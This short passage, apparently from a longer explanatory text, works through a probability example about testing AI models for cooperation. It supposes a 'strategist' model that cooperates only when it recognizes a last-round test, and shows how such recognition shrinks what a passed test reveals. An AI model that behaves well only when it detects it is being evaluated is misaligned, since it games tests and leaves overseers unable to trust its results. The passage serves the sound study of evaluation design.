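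Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to value cooperation or to be a strategist. A model that values cooperation always cooperates in a last-round test, while a strategist cooperates only if it recognizes the test. If a strategist would recognize one test in ten, a pass raises the probability that the model values cooperation from 50 to 91 percent. If it would recognize nine in ten, a pass raises the probability only to 53 percent. Repeating the test helps little if the same clues give it away each time. If a strategist would recognize every test, no number of passes would raise the probability above 50 percent.
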